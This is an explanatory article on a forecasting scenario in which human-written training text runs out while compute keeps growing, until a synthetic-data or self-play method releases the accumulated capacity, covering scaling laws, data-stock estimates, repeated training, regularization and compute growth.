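# A shortage of human training text followed by a synthetic-data or self-play breakthrough

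## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained mostly on text that people have written. The supply of that text grows slowly, while the computing power companies put into AI grows fast. Forecasters of AI progress have therefore considered a scenario in which text runs short, computing power keeps growing for some years, and a new source of training material then suddenly makes the accumulated computing power useful.

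In this scenario, the leading developers train on nearly all the good text they can get. They keep adding chips, but each larger model improves on the last by less than it once would have, and much of the new computing capacity goes to less valuable work. After a few years, one developer finds a way to make good training material without people. The method might be synthetic data (text that a model or program produces), self-play (in which a model creates the tasks or opponents it learns from), or a far larger supply of environments (task settings where a model acts and an automatic check scores the result). Because the developer already has the chips, it runs the method on all of them within months and makes several years' worth of progress at once.

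### Why compute needs text

A language model reads text as tokens, units of about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the prediction error, which is called loss. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a bigger model and more text.

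Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how to choose. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's limited size, N, and B/D^b is the penalty for its limited amount of training text, D. The fitted constants A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

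*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant as budgets grow, because the two exponents are nearly equal. The ratio is about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute on about a quarter of the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives only the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. To get a small model that is cheap to run, developers train it on far more text than the rule prescribes.

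Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put annual growth at fourfold for pretraining compute and 3% for web text. If model size and training text grow in proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text, so text would need to double every year to keep up.

The formula also gives the cost of not keeping up. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research group Epoch AI, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and they refitted the law to 240 reconstructed data points. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For a model like Chinchilla that makes the size penalty about 0.082 and the text penalty about 0.075. Together they form the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove. Working forward from there gives the following:

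| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss if text grows in step | Reducible loss if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10× | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 10,000× | 0.030 | 0.079 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 |

With fixed text, extra compute can shrink only the size penalty, not the text penalty. At ten times the compute, a model limited to the old text does only slightly worse than one trained with fresh text. At a hundred times, which takes a little over three years if compute grows fourfold a year, the model with fresh text has passed the best result that any amount of compute could get from the old text. So a data wall, the point at which human-written text can no longer keep pace with compute, would at first produce only mildly disappointing results.

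That calculation assumes that the model reads each token once. Developers can also make several passes over the same data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models to find out what this is worth. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion fresh tokens once. After that the value of repetition fades. Their formula for the effective amount of data is

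D′ = U + kU(1 − e^(−R/k))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and k a constant that they estimate at about 15. However large R becomes, D′ never exceeds 16 times U.

Even that ceiling depends on the training recipe. Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings the models overfitted, meaning they matched their training text so closely that they got worse at predicting new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual fixed this, and averaging the outputs of many separately trained models improved results further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combined result. Their datasets were thousands of times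 smaller than those of frontier models, so the figure may not hold at that scale, but it suggests that a developer with spare compute and no new text can still improve its models.

### Where the idea came from

The Chinchilla result turned attention from the size of models to the supply of text. A few months later, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications*, which argued that data, not size, now limited language models. According to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, the post used the original fitted values to illustrate the worry about running out of data. Those values put Chinchilla's text penalty at about 0.14, nearly twice the corrected figure. The early worry was therefore somewhat overstated, though the corrected law still attributes almost half of the reducible loss to limited text.

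In the widely read essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast human-level AI by about 2027 and named both parts of this scenario as ways the forecast could fail. Progress could stall if the breakthroughs needed to overcome the shortage of training data proved harder than expected, or a breakthrough could speed progress up. In this scenario, the stall comes first and the breakthrough follows.

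*The Data Wall is Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that language models could learn from text they write themselves, as modern chess programs learn by playing against themselves. A game of chess ends in victory or defeat, so the program can learn to prefer the moves that led to victory. A language model is trained to predict what a person wrote next, and text it has made up contains no new evidence about that. If a model wrongly learned that people say "fiddle dee dee" all the time, it would scatter the phrase through its synthetic text, and the next model would learn the error more thoroughly. This is a good objection for ordinary prose, but it is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a verifier (an automatic check) can decide whether an answer is right and so give the model a result to learn from, as victory does in chess.

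The post's author had heard rumours that the top firms were looking for ways around the data wall, but none that any firm had found one. Company leaders sounded confident, but they would sound that way whether they had nearly succeeded or merely needed to keep investors.

The idea reached a far larger audience in December 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he also compared data to a fossil fuel. *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) lists the ways forward he offered, including data that AI generates itself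 and models that weigh several answers before choosing one.

Opinion has stayed divided. In November 2025, Sutskever described a return from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research", according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*. That same month Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models and Sutskever's co-author on a 2014 paper, reported that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any the team had seen, and added "No walls in sight!" *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a Berkeley lecture by a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, sets Vinyals's remark beside Sutskever's from 2024.

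### What "overhang" means here

Writers often call the accumulated capacity an overhang, but they use the word in several ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a world where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software, so that many more systems soon follow the first. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says there is an overhang to the extent that leading labs could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially through larger training runs. Aschenbrenner wrote of a "test-time compute overhang", meaning that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning on a problem when millions might achieve far more. Strange Loop Canon's *Is AI hitting a wall* applies the word to data that developers have yet to use, which is nearly the opposite of a data shortage.

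Here, an overhang is computing capacity (installed chips and the power to run them) that could produce much more capable AI if someone supplied a missing input or method. The release is the gain in capability when someone supplies it.

*Cruxes for overhang* considers an overhang created by a government cap on training runs, and offers two simple models of what happens when the cap is lifted. Labs either catch up with the curve they would have been on without the cap, or resume progress at the old rate and never make up the lost time. The post places the truth somewhere between the two and gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A lab will do better at a 10^28 FLOP training run if it did a 10^27 FLOP run the year before. Progress also brings in revenue and talent, which lead to more progress.

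Under a cap, labs know exactly what they would do with their chips, and the overhang lasts until the law changes or somebody evades it. In a text shortage, labs are free to use the same chips for anything else that pays, and every good alternative makes the overhang smaller. The overhang ends with a discovery, which nobody can schedule and which one company may keep to itself. Labs would also stay in practice at running large clusters, which favours a quick catch-up. But investors may stop paying for chips if they see progress slow for lack of a method.

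The speed of progress after the breakthrough matters for safety because testing models and responding to them both take calendar time. AI Impacts compares two years of steady progress with two years of standstill followed by the same progress all at once. In the second case, nobody has had a chance to study intermediate models, and auditors and standard-setters are unprepared for the strong ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* raises the same concern about rapid progress from AI that improves its own algorithms.

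A stall would provide extra time, which some people would welcome. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research on slower progress: "Thank God we have more time." But AI Impacts argues that extra time is most valuable close to the dangerous level of ability, when safety researchers have more powerful models to work with and a clearer view of what they face. If a jump followed the stall, researchers would have more time early on but less during that later period.

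### Five conditions

The whole sequence needs all of these to hold:

1. Text limits training at the frontier while computing capacity keeps growing.
2. No other use of that capacity gives comparable gains in ability.
3. A working method arrives late, after a backlog of capacity has built up.
4. The method works at frontier scale soon after someone finds it.
5. Weaker versions of the method have not already taken most of the gain.

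According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining somewhat, but the overall pace of progress held up in 2025 because new techniques made up the difference. One of these was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. This is awkward for the scenario whether reinforcement learning counts as another use of the capacity or as an early form of the breakthrough. In the first case the capacity had a good use, and in the second the breakthrough came before a backlog had built up.

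How much computing capacity builds up before a breakthrough depends largely on how long the breakthrough takes. If capacity grows fourfold a year, a method that arrives after one year can use four times the original capacity, and one that arrives after three years can use 64 times as much. But idle chips are expensive, and the more of them a company has, the more it gains by finding a way to use them. A long wait is therefore plausible only if the problem is really hard, since companies would be trying to solve it.

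A hard problem can also be solved gradually. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and if labs have to work through a series of larger and larger runs, learning from each, the gains will be spread over the time those runs take.

Partial success has a similar effect, since each early version of a method that labs adopt delivers part of the gain before the breakthrough. In February 2026, Tramel told students that "synthetic pretraining is the way frontier models are built", mostly by having small models rephrase web pages. Tramel also called such data "a multiplier on real data, not a replacement for it (yet)". A method that did replace human text could still deliver a large gain.

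## When does human-written text run out, and how firm is the limit?

The scenario can begin only if developers use good text faster than people write it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of when developers will use up the stock of public human-written text. It compares that stock with the growth of training datasets and gives an 80% chance that the stock will run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The forecast dates from June 2024, and developers' disclosures since then allow a partial check.

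### How much text there is

Nobody can count the web's text directly, so Villalobos and colleagues multiplied three estimates. Google's index, their stand-in for the part of the web that search engines reach, holds about 250 billion pages. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training datasets. A token takes up about 4 bytes. Together these give

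250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Each input is a range, and simulations over these ranges gave a median stock of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the page count, which could be anywhere between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion. They estimated that Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens, and assumed that new writing increases the stock by at most 10% a year.

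Only some of this text is worth training on. Based on earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was usable. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. Using a fifth of 510 trillion tokens four times gives about 400 trillion, roughly the stock they projected for 2028. Epoch AI's summary gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. These totals include repetition, so the distinct, usable text amounts to only about 100 trillion tokens.

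### How fast developers use it

In 2024 the largest disclosed datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published since 2010 and found that datasets had grown 2.4 times a year. They made a second projection from compute. If training takes 6 × N × D FLOP and developers use 20 tokens per parameter, a compute budget of C calls for this much text:

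D = √(20 × C / 6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock of human-written text, and runs of that size were projected for 2028. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight.

Text runs out sooner if developers overtrain, training smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. At five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the date moves to 2027. Epoch AI modeled developers' profits and suggested that a hundred times the usual ratio might sometimes be profitable, which would move the date to 2025.

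The date when human-written text runs out depends only weakly on the size of the stock. If datasets grow 2.4-fold each year, a stock twice as large lasts nine or ten months longer, and a tenfold error in estimating the stock moves the date by less than three years.

Better ways of using text have already moved the projected date further than that. In 2022 the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. The finding that models can train on the same text several times with little harm raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these findings pushed the projected date four years later.

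### What has happened since 2024

The dataset sizes disclosed in 2025 fit the forecast well. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the limits of AI scaling, cites 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Qwen 3's dataset is 2.4 times the size of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 a year earlier. If datasets kept growing at that rate, they would go from 40 trillion to 400 trillion tokens by about the end of 2027. Epoch AI's page on dataset trends gives a faster growth rate of 3.7 times a year, which would bring that forward to early 2027.

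Compute is also close to the expected path. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If that growth continued, runs would be a hundred times larger, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, in the spring of 2028.

There is little evidence for 2026 because leading companies rarely publish the size of their datasets. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a Korean-focused model, reports a dataset of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from a public NVIDIA collection. This dataset is a third the size of Qwen 3's and reveals little about the largest developers. Nobody outside those companies can tell whether their datasets have kept growing on trend.

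Villalobos and colleagues may have been generous in assuming that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that one widely used open dataset keeps just 2.4% of a raw web pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 7 trillion. The figures are not directly comparable, because raw pools contain many duplicates. Developers can also loosen their filters. Jha and colleagues found that small models trained on one pass of unfiltered text did better than others trained on 32 passes of strictly filtered text. They expect the best policy to lie between those extremes, so a developer short of text would probably begin by accepting more mediocre pages.

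Restrictions on crawling could also shrink the stock. The estimate counts pages that Google indexes, whether or not their owners let AI companies copy them. A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers can still appear in search results, so its articles stay in the estimate. By the arithmetic above, losing half of all text this way would bring the date forward by less than a year. The loss could matter more if the sites that block crawlers also have the best writing, though blocking does not remove the copies that developers already hold.

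### Sparse models want more text

The forecast assumes dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token. This makes the model better for the same compute, but making the best use of that compute takes more text.

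Nesov estimated how much more. The developers of Llama 3 had found that their largest dense model did best with about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure. A study from January 2025 had found that a model using one in eight of its parameters at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model using one in 32 needs about six times as many. Multiplying gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. With N now standing for active parameters, the formula above yields:

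| Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Text for 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 40 (Llama 3, dense) | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 120 (one in eight active) | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 240 (one in 32 active) | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov expected that a data centre under construction in Abilene, Texas, would make a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP possible in 2026. A very sparse model trained there would need the entire stock of human-written text that Epoch AI had expected to last until 2028.

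The figure of 240 is uncertain. It combines two measurements from separate experiments, and Nesov says only that it might turn out to be the best ratio. Falling short of the best ratio also hurts performance less than the table suggests. Under the corrected Chinchilla law for dense models, a developer with half the ideal amount of text can train a model twice as large and do as well as a run at the ideal ratio with 16% less compute. With a quarter of the ideal text and a model four times as large, the effect is the same as losing about half the compute.

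### What another pass is worth

The cheapest way to make up a shortfall is to use the same text again. For a developer with 40 trillion unique tokens, the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, with its constant k at about 15, gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 5 | 200 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 10 | 400 trillion | 310 trillion |
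| 15 | 600 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 40 | 1,600 trillion | 600 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 640 trillion |

Fifteen passes would thus provide the equivalent of the 400 trillion fresh tokens that Nesov's sparse model needs, but training would have to process 50% more tokens than if they were all fresh. For the run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, Nesov considered 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens and doubted that this would work well. By the formula, those passes are equivalent to about 970 trillion fresh tokens, while the run needs 1,400 trillion.

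These numbers extrapolate the formula far beyond the original experiments, the largest of which used less than a trillion tokens. A commenter on Nesov's post suspected that very large datasets already repeat themselves, since they contain thousands of differently worded explanations of the same physics and descriptions of similar churches. Further passes over the data might then help less than they did in the experiments. One reply was that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, and that a second pass over good text can be better than a first pass over bad text. Nobody in the discussion could point to a test at the relevant scale.

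The formula has another weakness. It allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, and in practice too many passes make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm by training hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is

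L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

U is again the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats, so the third term treats repeated tokens as if they were fresh. The last term is an overfitting penalty that rises with repeats and model size and falls with the amount of unique text. P measures how prone the training recipe is to overfitting. In their fuller version, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

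For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the older law predicts the best results from seven passes over the data with a model of 950 million parameters, and the new one from three passes with 2.2 billion. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models and got a perplexity of 19.3 with the older law's settings and 17.7 with the new law's. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely next tokens left to choose from.) A later study of rewriting as a way to stretch text, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), also needed an added penalty of this kind to fit its results.

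Repeating text harms sparse models more than dense ones, even though sparse models need more text. Jha and colleagues trained dense models and mixtures of experts, a type of sparse model, with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. Performance began to degrade after about eight passes over the same text for the dense models and about four for the sparse ones. By 32 passes, the sparse models had lost their advantage and did worse than the dense ones. Overfitting depended on the total number of parameters, which a mixture of experts increases. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a related masking method helped a great deal. With strong enough masking, sparse models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes, but no method fully matched training on fresh text.

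### Stronger regularization and many models

Dropout is one form of regularization, the general name for techniques that stop a model from memorizing its training text. Another is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters towards zero. Kim and colleagues raised it to about 30 times its usual strength. Their figure of 5.17 times the data efficiency also relies on ensembling, which averages the outputs of several models, and is extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models. Regularization alone gives 2.29 times, also in the limit. An actual ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, reached 3.75 times.

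Running five models instead of one takes much more compute, but a developer can avoid most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. The advantage stayed about the same size when they repeated the main experiment with larger datasets, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

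Later work supports the central finding. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard weight decay cuts the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. In one of their tests, with 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made perplexity slightly worse under standard weight decay, from 22.9 to 23.1, but improved it from 21.7 to 20.3 under strong weight decay.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that for a dataset of 100 million tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' scaling law predicts that loss starts to rise once compute exceeds roughly 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. They traced this to Lovelace and colleagues' practice of holding weight decay and other settings fixed as models grew. They measured the best settings for about 100 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes over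 the data, fitted formulas to them, and allowed for ensembles. Loss then kept falling up to 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget they tried, where perplexity was 14% lower than the best result from the old recipe.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters using strong weight decay. They also trained them to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with random tokens hidden. Adding this technique to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. This modest gain suggests that much of the benefit of regularization comes from tuning weight decay well.

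Frontier developers have not yet reached the conditions of these experiments. Kim and colleagues' largest models had seven parameters per unique token of text. At that ratio, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have 280 trillion parameters, and eight passes over the text would take about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times the compute at which Epoch AI expected text to run out. Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that, with 40 trillion tokens, adding a second model to the ensemble becomes worthwhile at about 10^30 FLOP, although the rule comes from datasets 100,000 times smaller. Heavy regularization and ensembling therefore look like ways to use the computing capacity of the 2030s, and may do little for a developer who runs short of text in 2027.

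### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models seemed for a while to escape the limit on repetition. Ordinary language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, while diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same text gives the model a new prediction task each time.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best after about 50 passes over the data, and the diffusion models did best after about 500, with no sign of overfitting. When the researchers fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula to the diffusion models, the constant k was about 500 instead of 15. Taken at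 face value, this would make repeated training on a fixed body of text worth as much as training once on up to about 500 times as much text.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a smaller advantage at a somewhat larger scale. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters and 500 million unique tokens matched an ordinary model with three times as much text. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one. But diffusion needs much more compute, up to 16 times as much when both kinds of model are trained on fresh text in a single pass. Diffusion also took longer to catch up when there was more unique text, and with the larger datasets, of up to 96 billion tokens, it did not catch up before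 the experiment ended.

Both comparisons used standard weight decay, which is far too weak for an ordinary model that makes dozens of passes over its data. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens. Under standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, which is nearly a tie, since the method of scoring diffusion models overstates their loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had already traced most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, and found that ordinary models could match it with dropout and weight decay. Diffusion therefore appears to provide the same kind of gains as regularization, so the gains from the two are unlikely to add up.

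### Video, private messages and paid writers

Images and video could also serve as training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's online images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting about 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Even if these tokens taught a language model as much as text tokens do, which nobody has shown, adding them all to the indexed web would only multiply the stock by about four. If training datasets kept growing at their historical rate, developers would use up the addition in well under two years.

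Private text is also plentiful. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen at scale, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, much of the writing is poor, and the text is split among rival companies.

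Paying people to write more would cost too much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts may still be worthwhile for small amounts of specialized material.

### A wall or a slope?

A developer with no more text, and no more use for repetition, can still build larger models. According to Epoch AI's summary of the forecast, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens this alone could bring gains worth up to about 100 times the compute before progress levelled off. The corrected Chinchilla constants put the ceiling lower, at about 55 times, and they also show how quickly a developer would approach it:

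| Growth in compute with text fixed | Growth in compute that would do as well if text kept pace |
|---|---|
| 10× | 6× |
| 100× | 19× |
| 1,000× | 34× |
| Unlimited | 55× |

The limit takes effect gradually. The first tenfold increase in compute keeps more than half its value, and each later one is worth much less. Better training methods would slow this decline. The ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a method that makes text go twice as far supports four times the compute. Kim and colleagues used regularization to make text go 2.29 times as far. If that gain holds at frontier scale, it would support about five times the compute, or roughly one more year of growth at the recent pace.

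A developer who keeps adding passes over the data and parameters under the old settings would face a firmer limit, because loss would eventually stop falling and begin to rise. A company spending billions of dollars on training would probably fix this quickly, since the remedies are public and small experiments reveal the problem. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10%, and Villalobos and colleagues themselves thought developers would probably find a way past the shortage.

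The scenario is still possible if the slowdown is gradual, but the shortage and the recovery would both be smaller than the word "wall" suggests. A developer who increased compute a hundredfold on fixed text would get the results of a nineteenfold increase with enough new text. If a new method then supplied as much good training material as the developer could use, pretraining would recover the missing factor of about five, which is roughly how much training compute has grown each year since 2020.

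## Would the computing capacity really go unused?

A developer that runs short of good text will still have its chips and more on order. The scenario assumes that they will do little of value until the breakthrough comes. Whether that is plausible depends on what "unused" means.

### What can build up

Nobody can store computing power, so when a chip stands idle for an hour, that hour is lost, and somebody has usually paid for it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a high-end NVIDIA chip. At those prices, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year would waste $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion.

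Installed capacity builds up because the chips will still work next year, while unused chip-hours are lost. The lost hours matter less than one might expect, because capacity grows so fast. If it grows fourfold a year, the chip-hours of all earlier years add up to only a third of the current year's (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). If it grows 2.5-fold, they add up to two thirds. At either rate, saving every old chip-hour would give a developer less than one extra year's supply.

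A developer can save what it makes with its computing time, such as synthetic text, trained models and experimental results. But in this scenario nobody knows how to make good synthetic text until the end of the wait, so most of the text saved before then would be of little use. A large pretrained model keeps its value better, since a later method can start from it.

Capacity could be "unused" in three senses. Chips may be switched off. They may be running training that adds little, such as a thirtieth pass over the same text. Or they may be serving paying customers, but could be moved to training if training became worth more. A developer loses almost nothing by redirecting chips from low-value training, but if it redirects chips that serve customers, it gives up the revenue they bring in.

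### How fast capacity grows

Estimates of growth in computing capacity differ because they measure different things. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 chips, to the one due at Abilene in 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. The newer system can do roughly 160 times as many calculations per second, which is growth of 3.55 times a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that, across the whole market, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

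A breakdown by a commenter on Nesov's post explains most of the gap. The commenter expected better chips to contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, higher chip production 1.65, and a rising share of all chips going to the largest training run 1.5. The first two multiply to 2.2, close to Epoch AI's figure for the market, and the third brings the total to about 3.3. Nesov's period also includes the surge of 2023.

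The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute cannot rise forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only a little faster than the world total.

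The rate makes a large difference to how much capacity a three-year wait would add:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4× | 64× |
| Largest training system, 2022 to 2026 | 3.55× | 45× |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 35× |
| Chips sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 16× |
| A training system of fixed cost | 1.4× | 2.7× |

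The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI, which found that the record has doubled every seven months. The last row shows the growth rate if spending stops rising and only performance per dollar improves. Nesov expected the growth of training systems to slow to that rate by about 2029 unless AI became a transformative commercial success. At the recent pace, a single training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

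Capacity for some of the candidate breakthroughs is growing faster than raw computing power. Self-play and training in environments require a model to produce a lot of text while it works on tasks, much as it does when serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

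### Where the compute goes

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but in the available figures, the final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

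The pattern also holds for two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they listed their shares. Final runs accounted for about 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate each run's cost from its size and assumed chip prices.

Anthropic's figures are more recent, though they divide spending differently. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

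Final runs were less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and pretraining is only one stage of those runs, so a text shortage would directly affect only a small part of a developer's compute. Some experiments would also lose value, since many test ideas for pretraining. But a developer whose next pretraining run looked disappointing would have plenty of other work for its chips.

Reinforcement learning was already on that list. Epoch AI noted at the end of 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated early that year that they could keep expanding it at the same rate for only another one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Nesov thought that compute without enough text would probably go to other uses, such as training on video, unless reinforcement learning needed most of it. Neither use leaves chips idle, but training on video might well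 be the kind of low-value work described in the scenario.

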